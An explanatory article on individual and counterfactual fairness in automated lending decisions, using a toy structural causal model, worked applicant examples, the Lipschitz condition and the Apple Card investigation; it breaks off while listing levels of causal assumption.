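# Individual fairness as a continuity rule for similar people and their counterfactual twins

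## What the rule asks and the causal models behind it

Individual fairness is a principle for automated decisions about people, such as those on loans, jobs, university places and insurance. It holds that people who are similar with respect to the task should get similar decisions. A related principle, counterfactual fairness, compares each person with a hypothetical version of themselves. For example, a woman who applies for a loan should get the same decision she would have got as a man. Computer scientists defined both ideas mathematically in the 2010s. Group fairness, by contrast, compares statistics for whole groups, such as the approval rates of men and women.

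### One lender, two complaints

Lenders often use a classifier to decide on loans. A classifier is a procedure that takes an applicant's record and returns an answer. Many classifiers first compute a score, such as the estimated probability of repayment, and approve everyone whose score reaches a cutoff. A protected attribute, often called a sensitive attribute in the literature, is a trait, such as sex or race, that should not affect the answer.

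A hypothetical lender records each applicant's gender, education and income. Gender is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. Education and income are in standardised units where 0 is a reference level, so a negative income is an income below that level, not a debt. The lender adds education to income and approves every total of 2 or more. It does not use gender in the decision. Four people apply.

| Applicant | Gender | Education | Income | Score | Decision |
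|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | approved |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.95 | refused |
| Clara | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | refused |
| Dina | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | approved |

The approval rate is 50 percent for both men and women, and it would stay the same if a thousand people applied in the same proportions. An auditor who compares only the two rates finds nothing wrong. Ben can still object that Adam, who has the same education and almost the same income, got the loan. Clara's objection is that she would have been approved as a man. An auditor can't check her claim from the table, because it has no row for Clara as a man.

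Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, give several examples in which group rates match perfectly while the outcome for an individual is "blatantly unfair". They warn against doing business with the wrong members of a protected group. For example, a lender could choose men by creditworthiness and women by lot, yet approve both at the same rate. Group figures can also hide how much more rejected applicants must do to be approved. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, describe two otherwise comparable applicants who must earn $200 and $400 more, respectively, to win approval. In real mortgage data, they found that rejected women had to do more on average than rejected men to be approved, even under models that passed the usual group fairness tests.

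Complaints of this sort do reach regulators. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own property in common. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in 2021. The Department's analysts ran a regression on the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and found no violation of fair lending law, since women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. That result could not settle any individual complaint, so the Department also had the bank explain its decision in each case. The spouses typically had different credit scores, and sometimes only one of them was named on the mortgage. The couples and the bank disagreed about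 which facts make two people similar, with the couples looking to their shared money and the bank to each spouse's own history of borrowing.

American credit law has since moved away from group comparisons. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from the federal regulation on equal credit opportunity, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The bureau now holds that the underlying statute creates no liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy produces unequal outcomes for protected groups. The regulation still protects applicants from discrimination in every aspect of a credit transaction.

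### The two halves of the rule

Making a complaint like Ben's precise requires a distance, a number that measures how different two people are for the task at hand. As a simple illustration, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, add the difference in education to the difference in income and call two people similar if the total is below 0.1. Adam and Ben are 0.05 apart, so they count as similar.

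The rule has two halves. People who are close in the respects that matter for the decision should get close decisions, and so should each person and their counterfactual twins. A twin is the person as they would have been, according to a causal model, with another value of the protected attribute. "Continuity rule" is a description of the two halves together, not an established name. Researchers call the half about similar people individual fairness, or refer to the Lipschitz condition that Dwork and colleagues used to formalise it. They call the half about twins counterfactual fairness. Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) combined the two as CAPI fairness in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*.

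The word "continuity" comes from mathematics, where a continuous function has no jumps. The lender's decisions jump because a difference of 0.05 units of income separates a yes from a no. Any cutoff creates such a jump, which is one reason formal versions of the rule often use a person's chance of approval instead of the yes-or-no decision.

### What a structural causal model contains

Ben can argue his case from the lender's files and an agreed distance, but Clara also needs assumptions about how gender affects the other entries in her record. The files are observational data, which means they record what happened, without experiments. They show each applicant with only one gender, so they contain no counterfactual version of Clara as a man.

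A structural causal model is a way of writing such assumptions down. It is a set of equations that produces each recorded feature from its causes and a background variable. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi give a small model of gender (G), education (E) and income (I):

G = U_G

E = G + U_E

I = G + 2E + U_I

The three U terms are the background variables, each an unrecorded factor specific to the person. U_G is the toss of a fair coin. U_E and U_I follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and all three are independent. Within the model, U_E and U_I stand for everything that affects a person's education or income apart from the listed causes, though the 2025 paper describes them as intrinsic talents for education and for earning. The coefficients are invented for the example. It is hard to know whether anyone could learn the true equations from a lender's records.

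Each equation runs in one direction, from the causes on the right to the effect on the left. Being a man adds one unit to education. It also adds one unit to income at any given level of education, and each unit of education adds two units to income. The average woman in this model therefore has education 0 and income 0, and the average man has education 1 and income 3. Of the three-unit gap in income, one unit comes directly from gender and two come through education.

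The equations are causal because one can intervene on them. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines an intervention as replacing the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. This differs from selecting the people who happen to have that value. If a government could give everybody an education of exactly 1, income would be G + 2 + U_I, which averages 2.5 over a population that is half men. Among people who reach education 1 on their own, average income is about 2.62, because roughly 62 percent of them are men, and men in this model earn one unit more at the same education. Observational data are enough to find the 2.62, but calculating the 2.5 requires the equations.

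### Computing a twin

Finding a person's counterfactual twin takes one more step than calculating the effect of an intervention, because the question concerns a particular person rather than a population. Kusner and colleagues set out the standard three-step calculation of abduction, action and prediction. Here it is for Adam, whose record (G, E, I) is (1, 1, 1).

1. Abduction: recover the background values from the record. Since E = G + U_E, Adam's U_E is 1 − 1 = 0. Since I = G + 2E + U_I, his U_I is 1 − 1 − 2 = −2.
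2. Action: replace the equation for gender with G = 0.
3. Prediction: run the remaining equations with the background values from the first step. Education becomes 0 + 0 = 0, and income becomes 0 + 2 × 0 − 2 = −2.

Adam's twin is (0, 0, −2). Education has dropped by one unit and income by three, but the background values, which describe what is particular to Adam, are the same in both worlds. Without the abduction step, the calculation would return the average woman, with an income of 0, and lose the −2 that makes Adam a low earner for a man of his education.

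Clara has the same record as the twin, (0, 0, −2). Applying the same three steps to it, with gender set to 1, leads back to (1, 1, 1). The lender approves that record, so if the equations are right, Clara is right that she would have got the loan as a man. Adam is a different person from Clara's twin, but his record happens to match the one she would have had, and the lender's classifier uses only the record.

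Two features of the example do not hold in general. First, the background values are exact numbers because each equation adds its background variable to the other terms. In other models, a record only makes some background values more probable than others, so abduction gives a probability distribution and a person has a range of possible twins. This is why the rule can require that twins get either the same decision or the same chance of it. Second, the example codes gender with two values. An attribute with five values would give each person four twins, one for each other value.

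The equal approval rates were an accident of who applied. Across the whole population that the model generates, the lender's cutoff of 2 would approve about 74 percent of men and 26 percent of women. The lender could equalise the rates by lowering the cutoff for women to −2. In this model that would also settle Clara's complaint, since a woman's twin always scores exactly four points more than she does. But Ben would still be refused while Adam was approved, and he could now also point to women with his exact education and income who got loans. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same effect with a diagram in which separate cutoffs equalise the group rates but give close neighbours different decisions.

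### Why changing the recorded gender is not enough

People often use a much easier calculation instead of the three steps. An attribute flip changes the recorded protected attribute and leaves every other feature as it was. Adam's flip is (0, 1, 1), while his twin is (0, 0, −2).

Under the lender's formula, the flip scores 2, the same as Adam. The formula leaves out gender, so changing the gender entry can never change a decision. Clara's flip, (1, 0, −2), is refused, just as she was. A flip test would therefore clear this lender for every applicant, including the one whose complaint is justified under the causal model.

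The flip test goes wrong because it compares Adam with a woman whose background factors differ from his. Under the equations, a woman with education 1 and income 1 must have U_E = 1 and U_I = −1, whereas Adam has 0 and −2. She needs one more unit of each factor to reach the same record. Adam's counterfactual twin has the same background factors as he does, but her education and income can differ.

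Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, call the flip a "naive" counterfactual and raise a different objection, that it can produce combinations of features that rarely occur in the real population. Many features correlate with protected attributes for historical reasons. In the United States, for example, segregation has linked postcode to race, so changing an applicant's race but keeping the postcode can produce such a combination. They instead match each applicant with a real one from the other group who has similar finances and the same repayment outcome. This avoids implausible combinations and needs no causal model. But if education and income are among the matched features, Adam's match will be a woman close to (0, 1, 1), with the same head start in background factors as the twin produced by the flip. Popoola and Sheppard do not claim that their matches are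 causally valid counterfactuals.

The field's vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse. Benítez-Peña and colleagues define a person's "counterfactual counterpart" as someone identical in every non-sensitive characteristic, which is an attribute flip. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2023), in *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness*, note that earlier research often simplified counterfactuals in this way. A claim that a classifier treats people and their counterfactuals alike therefore means little unless the reader knows how the counterfactuals were calculated.

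The Apple Card regression has the same limitation because it compared women and men with equivalent credit characteristics, which held the credit record fixed. The Department advised couples that putting only one spouse's name on a mortgage makes it harder for the other to build credit. If gender influences whose name goes on the mortgage, some wives have counterfactual twins with longer credit histories and higher credit limits, and a comparison of men and women with equal credit histories would miss them.

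## Similar decisions for similar people

To avoid jumps like the one that left Ben without a loan, Dwork and colleagues have the classifier give each person a probability for every possible outcome, then draw the outcome at random using those probabilities. A loan decision has only two outcomes, so each applicant needs just one number, the chance of approval.

### The Lipschitz condition

Write h(x) for the probabilities that a classifier h gives to person x, and d(x, x′) for the distance between two people. The Lipschitz condition is

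D(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′) for every pair of people x and x′.

D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The constant L converts distance into permitted difference in treatment. Dwork and colleagues leave L out, which amounts to scaling d so that L equals 1. The inequality sets only an upper limit on the difference in treatment, so people at distance zero must have identical chances. People who are far apart may also have identical chances, but they don't have to.

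*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher 2021) gives an example from college admissions. Two applicants from the same high school have similar grades and test scores, and the distance between them is 0.01. One comes from a less wealthy family, which the distance doesn't take into account. An algorithm trained on past admissions gives the richer applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the poorer one 0.7. With L = 1, the gap of 0.2 is twenty times the limit of 0.01.

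Suppose a lender looks only at credit scores, the distance between two applicants is the gap in their scores divided by 100, and L is 1. Each point of credit score then justifies at most one percentage point of difference in the chance of approval. A cutoff at 650 breaks this rule, because it rejects an applicant with 649 and approves one with 651 when their chances may differ by at most two percentage points. The lender could instead keep the chance at zero up to a score of 600, then raise it by one percentage point per point of score until it reaches 100 percent at 700. The two applicants would then have chances of 49 and 51 percent, and they and every other pair would satisfy the rule. A steeper increase would break it, so under this distance at least 100 points must separate certain refusal from certain approval.

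These figures take D to be the total variation distance, which for two outcomes is the difference between two people's chances of approval. Dwork and colleagues also consider a relative measure, the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two people's probabilities for any outcome. This measure is much stricter about small chances. On the ramp, applicants with scores of 601 and 602 have chances of 1 and 2 percent. The ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is 0.69, far above the limit of 0.01, so the ramp fails. The relative measure also allows nobody a zero chance of approval unless everybody has one. An S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives 50 percent at 650, 62 percent at 700 and 73 percent at 750 would pass.

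Dwork and colleagues see a practical advantage in the relative measure. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so whoever sets the distance has to scale it so that very different people are close to 1 apart. The relative measure has no upper limit, so it doesn't need this scaling. It also gives the condition the same mathematical form as differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without revealing whether any one person's data was included.

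### Choosing among the classifiers that pass

Many classifiers satisfy the condition for a given distance, and Dwork and colleagues let the lender pick the one that suits its business. The lender assigns a loss to each combination of person and outcome. Solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, then gives the probabilities that minimise the average expected loss. The constraints are that every pair meets the Lipschitz condition and that each person's probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. A thousand applicants give 499,500 pairs and therefore many constraints, but computers can solve linear programs efficiently.

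Suppose two loan applicants have scores of 640 and 660, so their chances of approval may differ by at most 20 percentage points. If the lender expects to lose 1 unit by lending to the weaker applicant and gain 2 by lending to the stronger one, its best permitted policy is to always approve the stronger applicant and approve the weaker one with a chance of 80 percent, for an expected gain of 1.2. If the weaker applicant would instead cost the lender 2 and the stronger one bring in 1, the best policy is to refuse the weaker applicant and approve the stronger one with a chance of 20 percent, for an expected gain of 0.2. The distance between the applicants is the same in both cases, so the lender's expected gains and losses determine whether the rule raises the weaker applicant's chance or lowers the stronger one's.

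The condition still holds after any later step that uses only the outcome of the draw. Dwork and colleagues give the example of an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, and a bank used the segments to choose which credit card to show each visitor. If the network assigns segments by a lottery that satisfies the condition, the bank's choice of card for each segment satisfies it too. But the guarantee doesn't cover decisions based on the chances themselves. A lender who computes the chances on the ramp and then approves everyone above 50 percent brings back the cutoff at 650. Many real classifiers end with a cutoff, so a system can pass a test of its scores alone even though its decisions violate the condition.

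### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, use a different condition, with two numbers fixed in advance. Any two people within a distance delta of each other must get decisions that differ by at most epsilon. (The paper swaps the two letters.) This epsilon-delta condition doesn't directly limit how much decisions can differ for people further apart than delta, and it doesn't require people much closer than delta to get decisions much closer than epsilon.

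If delta is 0.05, or 5 points of credit score, and epsilon is 10 percentage points, a lender could raise the chance of approval in ten steps of 10 percentage points each, at scores of 623, 629 and so on up to 677. Any two people within 5 points of each other have at most one step between them, so their chances differ by no more than epsilon. Yet an applicant with 622 has no chance of a loan and one with 677 is certain to get it. These two applicants are 55 points apart, so under the Lipschitz condition with L = 1 their chances could differ by at most 55 percentage points.

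A continuous rule has no jumps, but it can be arbitrarily steep. If the probability of a decision rises from 0 to 1 between credit scores of 649 and 650, the rule is continuous, but in practice it is a cutoff. The table compares five rules, treating the credit score as a number that can take any value.

| Rule for the chance of approval | Continuous | Lipschitz with L = 1 | Epsilon-delta (5 points, 10 percentage points) |
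|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 650 | no | no | no |
| Ramp from 649 to 650 | yes | no | no |
| Ten steps, 6 points apart | no | no | yes |
| Ramp from 600 to 700 | yes | yes | yes |
| Refuse everybody | yes | yes | yes |

The Lipschitz condition implies the epsilon-delta condition but not the reverse, although Benítez-Peña and colleagues present the two as equivalent. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) notes that a classifier that is Lipschitz with constant L satisfies the epsilon-delta condition for any delta, with epsilon equal to L times delta. The staircase is a counterexample to the reverse implication. The difference matters when reading an audit, because passing at one scale doesn't show how the classifier treats people who are closer together or further apart.

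John and colleagues set a separate tolerance for each feature instead of using a single distance, and two people count as close if they are within the tolerance on every feature. For yes-or-no classifiers they set the permitted gap to zero, so two close people must get the same answer. If the tolerance for income is zero, two applicants with different incomes never count as close, and the lender can keep a sharp cutoff on income. Ben would then have no complaint. If the tolerance is unlimited for gender and zero for everything else, the condition becomes the attribute-flip test.

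### Why the rule leads to lotteries

If the possible applicants form a connected space, meaning one without gaps, a yes-or-no classifier can be continuous only if it gives everybody the same answer. Suppose a lender refuses at a score of 600 and approves at 700, and scores can take any value in between. Whatever the lender decides at 650, one half of the range still has a refusal at one end and an approval at the other. The same holds each time that half is divided again, and after ten halvings the two ends are less than a tenth of a point apart but still get opposite decisions. Since the halving can go on forever, there must be a score with refusals and approvals arbitrarily close to it, and the decision jumps there. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that, as a result, only constant yes-or-no rules meet the Lipschitz condition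 on a connected domain.

Real credit scores are whole numbers, so they have gaps, but tiny ones. With L = 1, applicants with opposite decisions must be at least 100 points apart, so a cutoff would pass only if nobody scored within a band of that width. Raising L doesn't usefully solve this, because at L = 100 applicants one point apart can receive certain refusal and certain approval, and every rule passes, however erratic. A lender who wants a meaningful limit and a way to tell good risks from bad ones has to give some applicants a chance of approval between zero and one.

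Fixed cutoffs fail in another way when applicants react to them. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, study people who can improve their features through effort. Suppose the cutoff is 650 and a loan is worth the effort of raising one's score by up to 20 points. Applicants between 630 and 649 raise their scores to 650 and get the loan, while an applicant with 629 doesn't try. Outcomes now jump at 630 instead of 650, and effort jumps there too, from none at 629 to 20 points of improvement at 630. Zuo and Khalili prove that a fixed cutoff breaks the Lipschitz condition for both outcomes and effort, however large the constant. The proof assumes that any difference between two people's features produces at least a proportionate difference in their scores, and that the cutoff is high enough to be out of reach for some applicants.

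A random cutoff can satisfy both conditions if the draw spreads it widely enough. The probability density of the cutoff must stay below a ceiling, which is lower for stricter conditions. If the lender draws the cutoff evenly from the range between 600 and 700, and applicants again stretch by up to 20 points, the chance of a loan rises steadily between scores of 580 and 680 instead of 600 and 700, at the same rate as before. To find the most accurate spread, Zuo and Khalili divide the range of cutoffs into bins and solve another linear program, which in effect puts as much probability as the ceiling allows on the bins with the lowest error. Their model assumes that applicants know the drawn cutoff before they decide whether to improve. Applicants could behave quite differently if the lender kept it secret.

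### The argument from like cases

Much of the condition's appeal comes from the old maxim that one should treat like cases alike. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) traces this maxim to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Fairness requires treating like cases alike.
2. A distance can express how alike two people are for the task.
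3. A classifier treats two people alike when it gives them similar chances of each outcome.
4. Therefore, a classifier that gives close people very different chances wrongs somebody.

The best-known objection to basing fairness on the maxim is that rejecting everybody satisfies it. Fleisher imagines a system that advises a college to deny every application. Similar applicants get similar treatment, but those who could have succeeded at college can rightly complain. In another of Fleisher's cases, the designers of a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending add the same large amount to everyone's score for no reason. The differences between people's scores stay the same, but everyone is worse off.

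Dwork and colleagues knew that constant classifiers satisfy the condition, and their linear program offers a partial answer, since a lender that makes money from good loans would not choose to refuse everybody. But that answer depends on the lender's motives, and an institution that wanted to turn everyone away could do so and still satisfy the condition. Fleisher considers the reply that universal rejection is bad or unjust but not *unfair*, and rejects it partly because a rejected student who called the treatment unfair would not be misusing the word. A narrower reply works better. The argument above is only that breaking the condition is wrong, and universal rejection doesn't break it. Universal rejection is a counterexample to the stronger claim that the condition captures what fairness is. Fleisher accepts that similar treatment may still be a necessary part of fairness. In *Precedent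 and Fairness*, Perry reaches a related position about courts, that fairness favours treating like cases alike if that means treating them correctly.

The gap is wider than Fleisher's cases suggest, because a lender can exploit it against a particular group. Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proves that one can "fold" a set of scores without moving any two of them further apart. Suppose the lender folds the credit scores between 650 and 670 before applying the ramp. This reverses the order of scores in that band, so 670 becomes 630, and lowers every score above the band by 40 points. An applicant with 670 now has a 30 percent chance of a loan, less than the 40 percent of someone with 640, yet the ramp on the folded scores still satisfies the condition. If most people in the band belong to one minority, the lender now favours the weakest borrowers among them and can later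 point to their poor repayment record. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy and list it among the abuses that their condition should prevent. Because the fold also lowers the scores of everyone above the band, it makes sense only for a lender who cares more about harming the minority than about that side effect.

One could try to close the gap with a lower limit on differences in treatment. In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva (2024) formulates an inverse condition, which requires the decisions people get to differ at least as much as the people do. This would rule out universal rejection, and Eva finds it about as well motivated as the original condition. But it would not prevent a uniform increase in everybody's risk score, because that leaves all the differences intact. Nor would it prevent a lender from replacing every applicant's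 chance p of approval with 1 − p, which reverses the ranking but satisfies both conditions whenever the original chances did. Both conditions limit only the size of the differences between people's decisions, so neither ensures that the right people come out ahead.

Some critics attack the maxim even as a necessary condition. In a formal analysis of legal reasoning, *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, Johnson and Jordan (2025) find that the maxim is far too demanding, rather than empty as its opponents often claim. It settles many more cases than most people would want, often in ways that legal theorists could not accept. One of their examples, which Fleisher mentions, is that the maxim forbids sharp age limits such as a minimum driving age. This follows from the halving argument, since somebody a day too young for a licence is very like somebody just old enough. A defender can answer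 that a fixed age is easy to announce and check, that a lottery for driving licences would be absurd, and so that the benefits of a clear line sometimes outweigh similar treatment. That seems right, but it makes similar treatment one consideration among several, and a lender can then make the same case for its cutoff.

Who sets the distance in the first premise is a separate dispute. Taking the distance as given, one objection to the premise about chances is that a lottery is an arbitrary way to hand out loans. Another is that a lottery can still give close applicants opposite results. If the lender makes a separate draw for the applicants with 649 and 651, about half the time one gets the loan and the other doesn't. Ben would hardly call that like treatment. The lender could instead draw a single cutoff between 600 and 700 and apply it to everybody. The two applicants would then get different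 results only 2 percent of the time, when the cutoff falls between their scores. Each applicant's chance is the same under either lottery, so both lotteries meet the condition, and it gives no reason to prefer the one with fewer split results. The prediction procedure that Zuo and Khalili describe makes a separate draw for each applicant.

The charge of arbitrariness also applies to a fixed cutoff for the people near it. The lender can rarely give a good reason for setting the line at 650 rather than 648, and a fixed line favours the same people every time. A lottery at least gives almost equal applicants almost equal prospects. This argument is convincing for someone with a score of 650, but less so for someone with 690, who has a 10 percent risk of refusal on the ramp and would have had none under the cutoff. Refusing such applicants also adds to the lender's errors.

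Ben-David and colleagues argue that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence. The Lipschitz condition fits this requirement well, because two people and the decisions made about them are enough to prove a breach, whatever happens to the rest of the population. Equal group rates don't fit it, because adding or removing one person can change whether the rates are equal. Ben-David and colleagues compare two complaints by a rejected university applicant. If the applicant later graduates with distinction elsewhere, that may show that the university made a mistake. If a friend with lower grades was admitted, the applicant has evidence of unfairness.

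But when two decisions are too far apart, the gap doesn't show which one was wrong. Perhaps the lender should have approved Ben, or perhaps it should have refused Adam. Ben-David and colleagues hold that a meaningful notion of individual fairness must identify the mistreated person, and they object that the Lipschitz condition doesn't. They suggest fixing this by ranking the outcomes. Approval is better than refusal, so the refused applicant has the complaint. The ranking also matters when an auditor totals complaints by group. If the only breach in a population is between a man and a woman, a measure that ignores the ranking counts it equally against both groups and can't show which is worse off.

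Even with a ranking, the condition doesn't determine how to correct unfair decisions. Ben-David and colleagues describe a group of similar people where the classifier approves one and refuses the rest. In a group of 100, the 99 who are refused have a valid complaint. The fix that changes the fewest decisions is to refuse the last person too, which removes all 99 complaints but makes that person worse off and helps nobody.

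### When similar treatment also equalises the groups

Treating similar people equally sometimes produces equal approval rates for groups. Dwork and colleagues showed that this depends on the earthmover distance between the groups. If we picture each group's credit scores as a pile of earth spread along a line, the earthmover distance is the smallest average distance we have to move the earth to turn one pile into the other.

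Suppose half the female applicants score 620 and half score 660, while half the male applicants score 640 and half score 680. Moving every woman up by 20 points turns one distribution into the other, so the earthmover distance is 0.2. If a classifier satisfies the condition with L = 1, its approval rates for women and men differ by at most 20 percentage points. This is because each woman can be paired with a man who scores 20 points more, and the chances of approval within each pair differ by at most 0.2, so the averages do too. Dwork and colleagues also prove that some permitted classifier always reaches the limit, as long as D is total variation, d obeys the usual rules for distances and no two people are more than 1 apart. In this example, the ramp from 600 to 700 reaches it, approving 40 percent of women and 60 percent of men. For the relative measure, they prove only the upper limit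 and leave open whether it is tight.

So if two groups are close in this sense, every permitted classifier treats them nearly equally, whatever the lender wants, but the condition offers the weaker group little protection if they are far apart. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority that makes up 10 percent of the population, in which 90 percent of people have low credit scores, compared with 10 percent of the majority. A company shows everyone with a high score an attractive loan advertisement and everyone with a low score a worse one. If it dislikes the minority, it can replace the worse advertisement with a hostile message, which drives away most of the minority but few of the majority. This doesn't breach the condition, because people with low scores all see the same message and are far from those with high scores.

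Requiring equal group rates on top of the condition can make the credit scores almost irrelevant. Suppose everyone in the minority has a low score. To give them the same chance of seeing the good advertisement as the majority, the company must show it to most of them, and then also to the majority's low scorers, who are close to them. Everyone ends up with nearly the same chance. For such cases, Dwork and colleagues propose keeping the condition within each group, requiring equal rates between the groups, and relaxing the condition across groups as little as possible. The looser epsilon-delta condition offers another solution, because it permits a gap of up to epsilon between the chances of a man and a woman at distance zero, while the Lipschitz condition requires their chances to be identical. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* uses this permitted gap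 to let decisions depend on the group, which brings the rates closer together.

Binns argues that the conflict between individual and group fairness is only apparent. On this view, people who seem to disagree about the two measures actually disagree about why the groups differ. Binns gives the example of a college that believes discrimination has lowered one group's scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, by an average of 100 points. The college could require equal admission rates, or it could equally well build the 100 points into the distance between applicants, so that an applicant from that group with 1500 counts as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1600. If the college thinks the gap reflects people's free choices, it has much less reason to do either.

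The theorem shows how such an adjustment works. In the example with men and women, suppose the lender decides that the men's 20-point lead is undeserved and treats a woman with 620 as equal to a man with 640. The earthmover distance drops to zero, and every permitted classifier now gives both groups the same approval rate. Binns is right that the principle of similar treatment doesn't force a conflict. But once a college or lender has chosen a distance, whether the two demands are compatible is a mathematical fact that moral argument can't change. The adjustment also applies to everyone in a group, including members who never suffered the disadvantage. Binns accepts a broader version of this point. Any classifier treats people with the same features the same way, so even an individually fair one generalises about them instead of judging each case on its own.

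Eva goes further and argues that group criteria can replace the Lipschitz condition. Eva proposes base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates, the shares of each group that default. If 10 percent of one group and 14 percent of another default, their average risk scores should differ by four percentage points. Requiring the average scores to differ by *no more* than that is a Lipschitz condition for groups. It needs no distance between individuals, because base rates already measure how alike the groups are. Base rates can reflect past discrimination, and Eva responds that this may call for preferential treatment in decisions based on the predictions, even if the predictions are fair.

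Eva examines the six abuses that Dwork and colleagues list. Four shut out a protected group, either openly or through a stand-in such as the applicant's neighbourhood. Base rate tracking and the Lipschitz condition handle these about equally well, since either can detect the abuse if it counts the groups or their members as similar. The other two are the self-fulfilling prophecy and "reverse tokenism", in which a lender turns down one well-qualified member of the majority to deny bias against the minority. Base rate tracking has trouble with both, because a lender can swap the risk scores of a strong and a weak applicant from the same group without changing the group's average. The Lipschitz condition can detect the swap, given a suitable distance measure.

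Eva replies that nobody has a principled way to find that distance, and that other group criteria, such as equal error rates, would expose a lender who made many swaps. This is a fair defence against systematic swapping, but it does little for a single strong applicant among thousands, because swapping one score barely changes any group statistic. That applicant could still show the unfair treatment by finding one similar person who got a loan.

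## The same decision for counterfactual twins

Ben needs evidence that a similar applicant got a loan, but such evidence doesn't help Clara. Adam got a loan, yet his education and income put him 4 units away from her, so the Lipschitz condition with L = 1 doesn't limit how differently the lender may treat them. Her complaint relies on the twin rule, or counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person and their counterfactual twins get the same decision or the same chance of it.

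### The definition and its variants

Kusner and colleagues call a classifier counterfactually fair if, for every record, every outcome y and every other value a′ of the protected attribute,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

A is the protected attribute, a is the person's actual value, X is the rest of the record and U stands for the background variables. Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) is the decision the person would get if an intervention set A to a′ and left U unchanged. Given everything on record about an applicant, the chance of each outcome must be the same for the applicant and for each twin. Both sides of the equation condition on the actual record, because that record is the evidence about U. For Clara, the chance of approval is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so the lender breaks the rule.

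A weaker rule would compare only averages, such as the approval rate if everybody were a man and the rate if everybody were a woman. Kusner and colleagues reject it because the two rates can match even if a classifier discriminates strongly against half the people and in favour of the other half. A stricter rule would require twins to always get the same result. It differs from the usual definition only when a classifier uses chance. Suppose a lender gives Clara and her twin a 40 percent chance each and draws separately for each. The lender meets the usual definition, but the two results agree only 52 percent of the time. Kusner and colleagues keep the usual definition, partly because it is unclear whether extra randomness of this kind is unfair.

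There is also an approximate form, which allows a small gap between twins. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, credit it to a 2017 paper by Russell and colleagues and write it as

P(|Ŷ_{A←a}(U) − Ŷ_{A←a′}(U)| ≤ ε | x, a) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, for example, the scores of a person and their twin must be within 0.05 of each other with at least 90 percent probability. Here δ is a probability, unlike in the epsilon-delta condition, where it is a distance. The approximate form is useful when experts disagree about the causal model, since a classifier can sometimes keep the gap small under several models at once.

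### Why leaving out the protected attribute is not enough

The lender already ignores gender but still breaks the twin rule, because gender affects education and income, which the score uses. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. People of one race also like red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else.

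Suppose the preference for red cars is X = A + U and the accident rate is Y = U. A is 1 for members of that race, who make up half the population, and 0 for everyone else. U is aggressiveness, with a variance of 1. If the insurer predicts accidents from the car alone, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.8, so it predicts 0.8 more for every member of that race than for their twin. If the insurer also uses race, the best prediction is X − A, which equals U and is the same for twins. The insurer has to use race to cancel its effect on the choice of car.

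However, adding the protected attribute does not always solve the problem. Kusner and colleagues also consider a university that predicts success after graduation, where discrimination affects that success. A regression that includes gender would use it to predict the effects of discrimination, so twins would get different predictions.

For the lender, separate cutoffs of 2 for men and −2 for women would have the same effect as the insurer's correction. Using them is equivalent to subtracting four points from every man's score, which leaves only the background variables, 3U_E + U_I, and approving everyone whose corrected score is at least −2. American credit law forbids discrimination by sex, so it would probably not allow separate cutoffs.

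An attribute flip also gives the wrong result for the corrected lender, which follows the twin rule. Ben's corrected score is −2.05. If the auditor changes only his recorded gender, the four-point deduction disappears and the score rises to 1.95, enough for a loan. But Ben's counterfactual twin also has less education and income, scores −2.05 and is also refused. The flip test therefore faults this lender, even though it clears the original one, which breaks the twin rule.

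### Three levels of causal assumption

Kusner and colleagues prove that a classifier satisfies the twin rule if it uses only information that the protected attribute doesn't affect. They describe three ways to find such information, each requiring stronger assumptions than the one before.

1. Use only recorded features that are not effects of the attribute. This requires knowing roughly what causes what, but no equations. Our lender would have nothing left to use, since gender affects both education and income.
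2. Assume a hidden trait that helps to produce the recorded features, and estimate it from the record. The estimate is a probability distribution, and the assumed trait should come from knowledge of the field.
3. Assume exact equations, so that each person's background values follow from the record. In the lender's model, these are U_E and U_I.

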